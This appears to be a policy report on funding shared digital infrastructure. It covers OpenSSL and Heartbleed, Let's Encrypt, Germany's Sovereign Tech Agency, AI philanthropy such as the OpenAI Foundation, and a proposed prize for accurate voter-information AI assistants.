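OpenSSL's foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to an essay by its fundraiser, Steve Marquess, that Zeus News reproduced. That would buy eight hours of work at the team's consulting rate of $250 an hour. The foundation also earned money from contracts, though never more than $1 million in a year. Stephen Henson was the only team member without an outside job.

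The contracts did little to maintain the code because customers paid for particular features and almost never for reviewing or tidying what was already there. The foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out. US defence agencies had paid for years to have part of OpenSSL validated under FIPS 140, a federal standard for encryption software, but Marquess thought the validations did "nothing to improve the overall quality of OpenSSL itself".

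Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014. OpenSSL let a computer check that a connection still worked by sending the other computer a short message and getting it back. The faulty code didn't check the message's stated length, so an attacker could overstate it and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever else was in the other computer's memory (ADTmag, *Learning from Heartbleed*, 2014). That could include passwords and the private keys that protect a website. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites.

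The faulty code was public for two years before researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon found the mistake. Banks, governments and multinational companies all used OpenSSL, and each could assume that somebody else was checking it.

### What industry paid, and for how long

About 200 people donated roughly $9,000 in total in the week before Marquess wrote his essay. Much larger sums came through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund that the nonprofit Linux Foundation launched on 24 April. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others agreed to give $300,000 each over three years, according to LXer. The fund had reached $5.4 million by the end of May, according to InternetNews' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014), but OpenSSL had to share it with other projects.

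The fund paid for a security audit and two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years, according to OpenSSL (2023). Donations paid for two more developers. Walden found that by the end of 2016, monthly code changes had tripled and the code had become simpler. Reported vulnerabilities also rose, from 66 in the roughly 16 years before Heartbleed to 110 in the five years after it. Walden concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody is looking. An election office that has received no complaints about its chatbot could be wrong to assume it has few faults, as OpenSSL's users were before 2014.

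OpenSSL's managers expected the fund to be temporary and looked for a replacement. Sponsorship varied too much from year to year to pay salaries, so since 2020 their main income has come from support contracts. By August 2023 OpenSSL had just over 70 contracts, which paid for eight full-time staff. Some customers wanted fixes for old versions, and others wanted to use OpenSSL's FIPS certificate for their own products because a government rule requires US federal agencies to use validated encryption. That rule made the validation Marquess had complained about one of the project's best sources of income.

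The OpenSSL Corporation now supports the library for businesses, and a separate foundation, which relies on donations, supports it for non-commercial users. The corporation had 21 staff in 2025, took all its revenue from support contracts and came close to breaking even, according to OpenSSL Corporation (2026). Customers renewed 86% of their contracts. At that rate, if every contract came up for renewal once a year, fewer than half would remain after five years, so the corporation has to keep finding new customers. VotingWorks, which has both sales and donations, hopes to become self-supporting in a similar way.

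OpenSSL pays its engineers by selling support, but donors still fund work that customers might not. In the 2024 financial year, a gift from Alpha-Omega, an industry-funded security programme, paid for an outside audit of the library (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). The OpenSSL Software Foundation publicly recognises sponsors for gifts of any size, and its top tier starts at $100,000 a year.

### Let's Encrypt costs less than a cent per website

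Before Let's Encrypt, website owners often had to buy certificates and install them by hand, and only 39% of page loads were encrypted. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit formed in 2014, made certificates free and automated the process. The table uses figures from Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025). The last column divides the budget by the number of sites.

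| Year | Engineers | Budget | Sites served | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | $1.0m | 300,000 | $3.33 |
| 2018 | 8–9 | $2.6m | 63 million | 4.1 cents |
| 2025 | 12 | $4.5m | 500 million | 0.9 cents |

The service grew from 492 million sites to 762 million during 2025, and on some days it issued ten million certificates, according to ISRG (2025). At 762 million sites, the same budget comes to about 0.6 cents per site. Between 2018 and 2025, each additional site added less than half a cent to the yearly budget.

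Let's Encrypt's costs grow slowly because it isn't involved in most visits to a website. Its software checks that the applicant controls the site, then issues a certificate that the site can use for up to 90 days. The main exception was a service that let browsers check whether a certificate was still valid. It handled billions of requests a day, and Let's Encrypt closed it in August 2025, mainly to protect users' privacy but also because it was expensive to run.

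ISRG's income is much less steady than its costs. It fell by 36% in 2023, to $5.2 million, while spending on Let's Encrypt and ISRG's smaller projects reached $7.8 million, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*. Charities sometimes record all of a multi-year grant in one year, which may exaggerate the fall. ISRG had run a surplus in each of the previous seven years, so it could cover the gap from savings. Income recovered to $9.6 million in 2024, and ISRG ended that year with net assets equal to nearly eight months of spending.

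### Why competitors pay for the same service

In 2016 most of Let's Encrypt's money came from corporate sponsors (Let's Encrypt, 2016). By 2025 sponsorship made up 40% of the income of ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, while grants made up 24% and other contributions 23%. ISRG's *Public benefit Internet infrastructure is not a “one-and-done” project* reports more than 80 sponsoring organisations and thousands of individual donors.

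Of the 19 sponsors that joined Let's Encrypt in 2015, 17 had given every year up to 2023, according to its *Thank you to our 2023 renewing sponsors* (2023). That is an average loss of less than 2% a year. The early sponsors include competing web hosting companies, such as OVHcloud, Hostpoint and SiteGround, as well as IdenTrust, which issues certificates itself.

Hosting companies compete on price, speed and service, and all of them benefit if their customers' sites are secure. Free certificates also save them money and reduce support calls. In ISRG's *Sponsors and Donors*, an OVHcloud executive stresses that developers can give their users a better experience. Because a nonprofit runs the service, no sponsor has to depend on a rival for it. Employees of Cisco, Amazon Web Services, OVHcloud and Mozilla hold only four of the ten seats on ISRG's board.

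These benefits explain why companies want Let's Encrypt to exist, but a company that pays nothing gets the same certificates, which is the free-rider problem. Suppose a host with one million sites would have to pay $1 a year for each certificate if Let's Encrypt closed. A $50,000 sponsorship would pay for itself only if it cut the yearly risk of closure by five percentage points, which one sponsor among 80 is unlikely to do. A host with 50 million sites would need a reduction of only 0.1 points. This kind of self-interest can therefore explain why the largest sponsors contribute. Smaller ones probably also value the publicity or think the work deserves support.

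### How browser makers enforce quality

Let's Encrypt's certificates would be useless if browsers rejected them. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which certificate authorities their software trusts. They require authorities to follow detailed common rules and to pass an outside audit every year. Each authority hires its own auditor, the arrangement Anderson criticised, but browser makers can reject a poor audit. Public logs of new certificates also let outsiders look for mistakes.

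Google has acted on the threat of exclusion. In 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established commercial authority that had repeatedly failed to follow the rules. Entrust sold its public certificate business the following year.

In January 2022 Let's Encrypt found an error in one of its methods for checking who controls a site, and had to revoke about two million certificates at short notice. It publishes detailed reports on such incidents, and its managers believe this has increased trust in the service. The rules for certificates are also getting stricter. By 2029 no publicly trusted certificate may last more than 47 days, and ISRG plans to shorten its standard certificates from 90 days to 45 by February 2028.

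Donors to Let's Encrypt can't save money by leaving out the audits, because the service would have no users without them. OpenSSL had no equivalent audit requirement in 2014, so any company could put the library in its products even if no one had checked the code.

### Germany's public fund for maintenance

Germany pays for some of this work with taxes. The Sovereign Tech Fund, which began investing in 2022, supports open software that many other programs depend on. In 2024 it became part of a larger Sovereign Tech Agency, which also runs programmes to find software flaws and support the people who maintain the code, according to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*.

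The figures up to 2024 come from the encyclopedia article *Sovereign Tech Agency*. The 2025 figures come from heise online's *Budget 2025*, which reported a decision by parliament's budget committee. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass that budget.

| Year | Budget |
|---|---|
| 2022 | €13m |
| 2023 | About €22m |
| 2024 | Up to €16m |
| 2025, as planned by the committee | Almost €29m, including about €18.4m for the fund |

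Developers apply for money to do specific work within a limited time. The agency looks for components that are widely used but poorly maintained, often because volunteers look after them in their spare time. By late 2024 it had received 500 applications worth €114 million and provided €23.5 million, according to heise online's *More than funding*. The money went to more than 60 technologies, an average of a little under €400,000 each.

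One of the larger awards, €1.44 million, went to ISRG's Prossimo project, according to PrivacyTools' *Sovereign Tech Agency*. Prossimo replaces important software with versions written in languages that prevent many memory errors, the type of mistake that caused Heartbleed. One of its projects, Rustls, could replace OpenSSL.

The agency was still making awards in 2026. According to ISRG, it gave €1 million to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers, which may one day be able to forge today's certificates. The award is roughly a quarter of what the service costs to run for a year. ISRG's *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt* proposes a new format to prevent such forgery. Supporters also want a European fund on the same model. Reda (2026), in *Ein Europäischer Sovereign Tech Fund*, argues that it would improve Europe's competitiveness and security. Reda works for GitHub, a Microsoft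 company that hosts much of the world's open software and would benefit if that software were better maintained.

A public fund can pay for a large repair or upgrade before a disaster prompts companies to contribute. It is less suited to paying permanent salaries, because its awards are temporary and its budget can fall by a quarter in a year, as it did in 2024.

### Which conditions hold for civic AI?

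Free infrastructure seems most likely to keep its funding when its costs are low and predictable, and when many organisations that can pay depend on it and notice if it fails. OpenSSL's history suggests that dependence alone isn't enough.

| Condition | OpenSSL before 2014 | Let's Encrypt | AI assistant for voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that can pay depend on it | Yes, but few contributed | Yes | Mostly individual voters do |
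| Low, predictable costs | Low because much of the work went undone | Yes | Costs rise with every answer |
| Payers notice failures | Not for two years | Usually, through browser warnings | Rarely |

Running costs are an obvious difference. At the five cents per answer assumed earlier, 100 million answers would cost $5 million, more than Let's Encrypt's 2025 budget. Cheaper models would reduce this, but costs would still rise with use and peak just before an election.

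A nonprofit could avoid most of that expense by following Let's Encrypt's example and staying out of each conversation. It could maintain a record of the voting rules and a set of test questions, while AI companies answered voters. Paying one person in each state $80,000 a year to keep the rules up to date would cost $4 million a year, however many people used them. Democracy Works already does much of this work for OpenAI and Google.

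AI companies depend on accurate voting data just as hosting companies depend on certificates, so they are natural sponsors. But there are far fewer AI companies than hosting companies. If six companies shared the $4 million equally and one left, the others would each have to pay 20% more. With 80 equal sponsors, the increase would be just over 1%.

When a website's certificate expires, visitors get a warning and the owner soon hears about it. No warning appears when an AI assistant gives someone the wrong deadline, but regular published tests could show these mistakes to the companies and their customers. At the rates used earlier, testing one assistant six times a year in all fifty states would cost about $3 million in marking.

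No one has as much power over voter assistants as browser makers have over certificate authorities. States could come closest by linking from their election websites only to assistants that had passed an independent test. That would give companies a reason to pay for testing, though voters could still use any chatbot they liked.

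## New AI philanthropy: Current AI, the OpenAI Foundation and AI company founders

AI companies' founders and charities have promised far more money than civic AI needs. Most of it is still held in company shares, and little of what donors have paid out has gone to elections, benefits or other civic functions.

The largest donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation received shares in the commercial company and rights to more. The shares and rights were worth about $167 billion in total at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

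### From shares to grants

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the problems that more capable AI brings. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it towards the $25 billion. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

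| OpenAI Foundation | Amount | Share of its OpenAI holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and share rights, end of 2025 | $167bn | 100% |
| Commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience | $25bn | 15% |
| Grants approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1bn | 0.6% |
| Grants made in 2025 | $41m | 0.02% |

The 2025 figure is a poor guide to the future, because the Foundation had its new wealth for only about two months of that year and was still hiring programme heads the following spring. It has since approved grants quickly, but most of the $25 billion it has committed has no named recipient yet, so charities can't use that money to pay staff.

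### What has reached public services

The OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes are life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Elections are not a priority programme, and the foundation's grants for community groups and cities come closest to funding civic functions.

| Programme | Sum | Average grant | Connection with civic functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First People-First AI Fund, from 2025 | $50m | $195,000 in the first round | Slight: mostly community and health work |
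| Second People-First AI Fund, October 2026 | $50m | $307,000 | One of three themes includes help with benefits |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50m | Open call for proposals | Direct |
| Forecasts for farmers, over three years | $60m | $10m | Governments help to deliver the forecasts |

The first fund gave $40.5 million to 208 groups in December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called this OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then. The fund's remaining $9.5 million went mainly to health organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. One of them, Dollar For, helps people on low incomes apply to have hospital bills forgiven.

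The second fund is more relevant. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes 163 recipients, including a legal aid office in California that is testing AI for taking on new clients and producing material in several languages. Another recipient, in North Carolina, uses AI in its office work and has helped rural schools double their income from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. This result doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

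These grants are unrestricted, so a legal aid office can spend the money on checking its assistant's answers but doesn't have to. If the fund's three themes received equal shares, about $17 million would go to community support, the theme that includes benefits. Adding the entire city programme would bring the total to $67 million, or about 7% of the grants the Foundation approved in those eight months.

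The city programme is the clearest case of new AI money for public services. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of America's oldest large charities, announced it jointly with the OpenAI Foundation and invited cities worldwide to propose uses of advanced AI in areas such as public health. The $60 million for farmers lasts longer. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), it pays six organisations over three years to work with governments on weather and crop-disease forecasts for 100 million farmers, which works out at 60 cents per farmer.

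OpenAI also makes grants as a company. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in cash, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for 14 six-month projects, an average of about $71,000 in cash per project. One project will simulate how households respond to government payments and compare the results with real households' behavior. Another will test whether AI, with people checking its work, can assess how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government. A public hospital in São Paulo will evaluate a clinical AI system before using it on patients.

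Other foundations' AI funding can also leave out civic functions. Ten American foundations support Humanity AI, which opened a $10 million call for projects in September. Its *Open Call for Proposals* covers education, work and the economy, and the arts and humanities, so a group that wanted to test voter assistants would struggle to qualify. Where a project relies on AI models, Humanity AI (2026) will give priority to open ones.

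### Current AI's target and its first chatbot

Current AI, a partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, wants to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. It started with about $400 million in commitments, or 16% of the target, from backers including the French government, Google and Salesforce. Commitments can take years to be paid.

Its first product, Alpha Chat, is an experimental chatbot that contributors assembled from open-source parts in seven weeks. It runs on the Swiss model Apertus. According to EPFL, users can see which tools the chatbot uses and how much time and energy they have spent, and can delete all their data with one click.

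Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation compared open-weight models on the origins of their data, openness, governance and command of different languages. Those are sensible criteria for a public model, but they leave out factual accuracy, a known weakness of Apertus. The finished chatbot would need its own test in any case.

Seven weeks is a reasonable time for a prototype, and Current AI has allowed 12 months for a fuller product. A general chatbot would still need much more work before a benefits office could rely on it.

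### What Anthropic's founders have promised

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge has no fixed dollar value because most of that wealth is in Anthropic shares. A founder with $10 billion of shares would owe $8 billion under the pledge, but only $4.8 billion if the price fell by 40%.

Anthropic has filed to list its shares on the stock market, which would make the pledge easier to keep. Shareholders in a private company can usually sell only when it allows them to. Once the company is listed, they can sell to anyone, typically after a waiting period of some months, or give shares to a charity that can sell them the same day. US tax law also generally lets donors deduct the full market value of listed shares they give to a private foundation, whereas the deduction for unlisted shares is usually limited to what the donor paid.

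A listing doesn't determine when the founders give or what they support. They could keep the pledge in full over several decades without funding any tests of voter assistants.

### A forecast of $37 billion to $100 billion a year

The Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies poverty and aid, reports that the AI boom could produce $37 billion to $100 billion of charitable spending a year over the next few years. The forecast depends on how quickly donors spend. To reach that range, they would need $740 billion to $2 trillion in assets if they spent 5% each year, or $370 billion to $1 trillion if they spent everything in ten equal annual instalments. At 5% a year, the OpenAI Foundation's holdings would supply about $8.4 billion, less than a quarter of the $37 billion. Reaching even $37 billion a year would therefore require other very rich donors to sell shares and give the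 money away soon.

Donors may also struggle to find organisations that can use so much money. Spending $37 billion a year would take about 120,000 grants of $307,000, the average in the second People-First fund. Many civic projects need much less than that. The election specialist Genevieve Shea, for example, asked for $35,000 to write an open set of test questions.

The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, is trying to increase the supply of projects. In 2025 it published *The Launch Sequence*, 16 proposals for things it thinks America needs but won't build fast enough by default. One proposal inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme. Another proposal's author won grants to explore starting a nonprofit that would remove memory errors such as Heartbleed from open-source code and critical infrastructure.

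Anyone can now pitch a new idea to IFP at any time. The pitch must be 200 to 400 words and explain why the market won't solve the problem quickly enough. IFP helps the best applicants write a full plan in 8 to 14 weeks, pays them $10,000 when it publishes the plan, and introduces them to donors. A shared test for voter assistants would fit these rules well, since IFP's subjects include adapting institutions to AI.

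IFP also thinks donors can spend too early. In the foreword to its 2025 collection, IFP argued that formally verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better AI could suddenly make it affordable. It suggested measuring AI's progress and fixing slow government purchasing in the meantime. The case for waiting is strong for proofs, because their cost is falling, but weaker for a table of ballot deadlines, which voters need at every election.

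### Wealth tied to one company, and short grants

If OpenAI lost half its value, the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment would rise from 15% to 30% of the Foundation's holdings, and the Foundation could still pay it. A grant tied to the yearly value of the Foundation's shares would be cut in half. Such a fall is possible. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

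AI donors could also run short of money at the same time. A fall in AI shares would hurt the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and the AI companies that might sponsor voting data. Let's Encrypt is less exposed to this risk because its sponsors include web hosts and other businesses that don't all depend on AI.

Short grants are a more immediate problem. Most recipients in the second round of the People-First fund are new, so most of the 208 groups in the first round did not get another grant from it. Spreading money widely lets more groups experiment, but a group that has hired someone to maintain an AI tool must soon find another way to pay them.

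An endowment, a sum that a charity invests to produce income, would deal with both problems. At the rates used earlier, keeping voting rules up to date in every state and testing one assistant six times a year would cost about $7 million a year. An endowment of $175 million, about 0.1% of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings, could cover this by spending 4% a year, if its investments also kept pace with inflation. The charity would need to sell any AI shares it received and buy a wide mix of investments, or its income would still depend on the companies it was testing.

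### Donors with something to sell

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to governments, and each has supplied the model behind GOV.UK Chat. A city that tries advanced AI with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation may later become a paying customer of OpenAI, which the Foundation controls. The grant could help residents and still give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors.

Funding tests creates a sharper conflict of interest. Taylor wrote that the AI resilience programme would support independent testing and stronger industry standards. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the programme, co-founded OpenAI and also advises IFP on *The Launch Sequence*. A testing laboratory that needed the programme's money might hesitate to publish a damaging result about ChatGPT, even if nobody asked it to hold back.

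The Foundation replies that recipients of the People-First fund have "full autonomy to choose—or not—any tool or platform". OpenAI also says that technology companies shouldn't make society's choices about AI alone, and that it wants independent groups to challenge its assumptions. Unrestricted cash is good evidence for the Foundation's claim, because recipients can spend it on a competitor's model or on no AI at all. OpenAI's own grants are weaker evidence, because up to half of their value is credit for its models.

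To make a test independent, a donor could give several years' funding upfront to a body that chooses the testers and publishes every result, so that the donor has no later payment to withhold. Freedom to choose a product doesn't make a test independent.

### Paying for results instead of effort

Most grants pay for effort, such as a year of an engineer's salary, whether or not the work succeeds. Economists call this push funding. Pull funding, such as prizes and advance market commitments, pays only for a verified result. Advance market commitments are binding promises to buy, which states could also make.

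The Center for Global Development argues that pull funding works best when funders know what they want but not who can make it. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation began the first large commitment of this kind, promising $1.5 billion for vaccines suited to poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The Gates Foundation's $50 million, about 3% of the total, helped to start a programme funded mostly by governments.

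Such commitments remain rare because they are expensive, take a long time to design and need an institution that can run them. The center proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold the money, write standard contracts and arrange independent checks. This would give companies less reason to fear a donor losing interest before they finished. The center's list of $10 billion to $12 billion in possible schemes covers health, pandemics and climate, but not civic software.

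### An illustrative prize for voter assistants

Suppose a funder promises $1,000 a year for each election office served by any assistant that answers 3,000 test questions on the state's rules without an error. An independent body runs the test six times a year, and each pass earns a sixth of the annual payment.

If one supplier served all 8,000 offices and passed every time, it would earn $8 million a year. The funder would also pay the testers about $3 million, for a total of $11 million a year, or $55 million over five years.

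A supplier would enter a state only if its expected income exceeded its costs:

q × $1,000 × n > C

Here q is the chance of passing a test, n is the number of offices it serves in the state, and C is its yearly cost there. The average state has 160 offices. Keeping the rules up to date costs $80,000 a year, not counting the cost of answering questions.

| Assistant's true error rate | Chance of passing each test | Expected income in an average state |
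|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $8,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | $36,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | $119,000 |

The prize strongly rewards quality, since only the best of these assistants covers its costs. But even that assistant has only a 17% chance of passing all six tests in a year, so good services would often fail. A supplier with an error rate of 1 in 2,000 would beat the standard and still lose money. A longer test that allowed a few errors would separate good assistants from bad ones more fairly, but marking it would cost more.

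Unlimited attempts would create the opposite problem by letting suppliers pass by chance. If a supplier with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 entered 20 slightly different versions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The testers would have to limit entries and keep the questions secret.

Paying suppliers per office would also favor states with many offices over states with many voters. A supplier could earn at most $58,000 from California's 58 counties, less than it costs to keep the state's rules up to date. Wisconsin, where about 1,850 towns and cities run elections, would bring in $1.85 million, although California has about six times as many registered voters. Paying $80,000 per state plus 2 cents per registered voter would cost roughly the same nationally and remove most of this distortion.

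The funder must also define "served". If an office only has to put a link on its website, a supplier could collect the money for an assistant that nobody uses. Paying for each answer would encourage suppliers to split one useful reply into several. A minimum number of real users per state, checked by the testers, would be harder to exploit.

Small nonprofits would struggle to compete because they would be paid only after doing the work. A large AI company already has a model and has the money to keep going if it fails a few tests. The funder could offer small grants for early development, which would combine push and pull funding. In some states, bans on private election money might stop offices from accepting the free service, so the prize would have to cover assistants that voters use directly.

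Finally, an assistant needs money for as long as people use it. Unlike a pneumococcal vaccine, it must be updated when a court changes a deadline, or its answers will be wrong. If the prize ended after five years, suppliers would lose their reason to keep passing the tests unless states had agreed to take over the payments. The funder could include this handover in the offer, for example by paying the full amount for two years and then reducing its share each year as the state's share rose.
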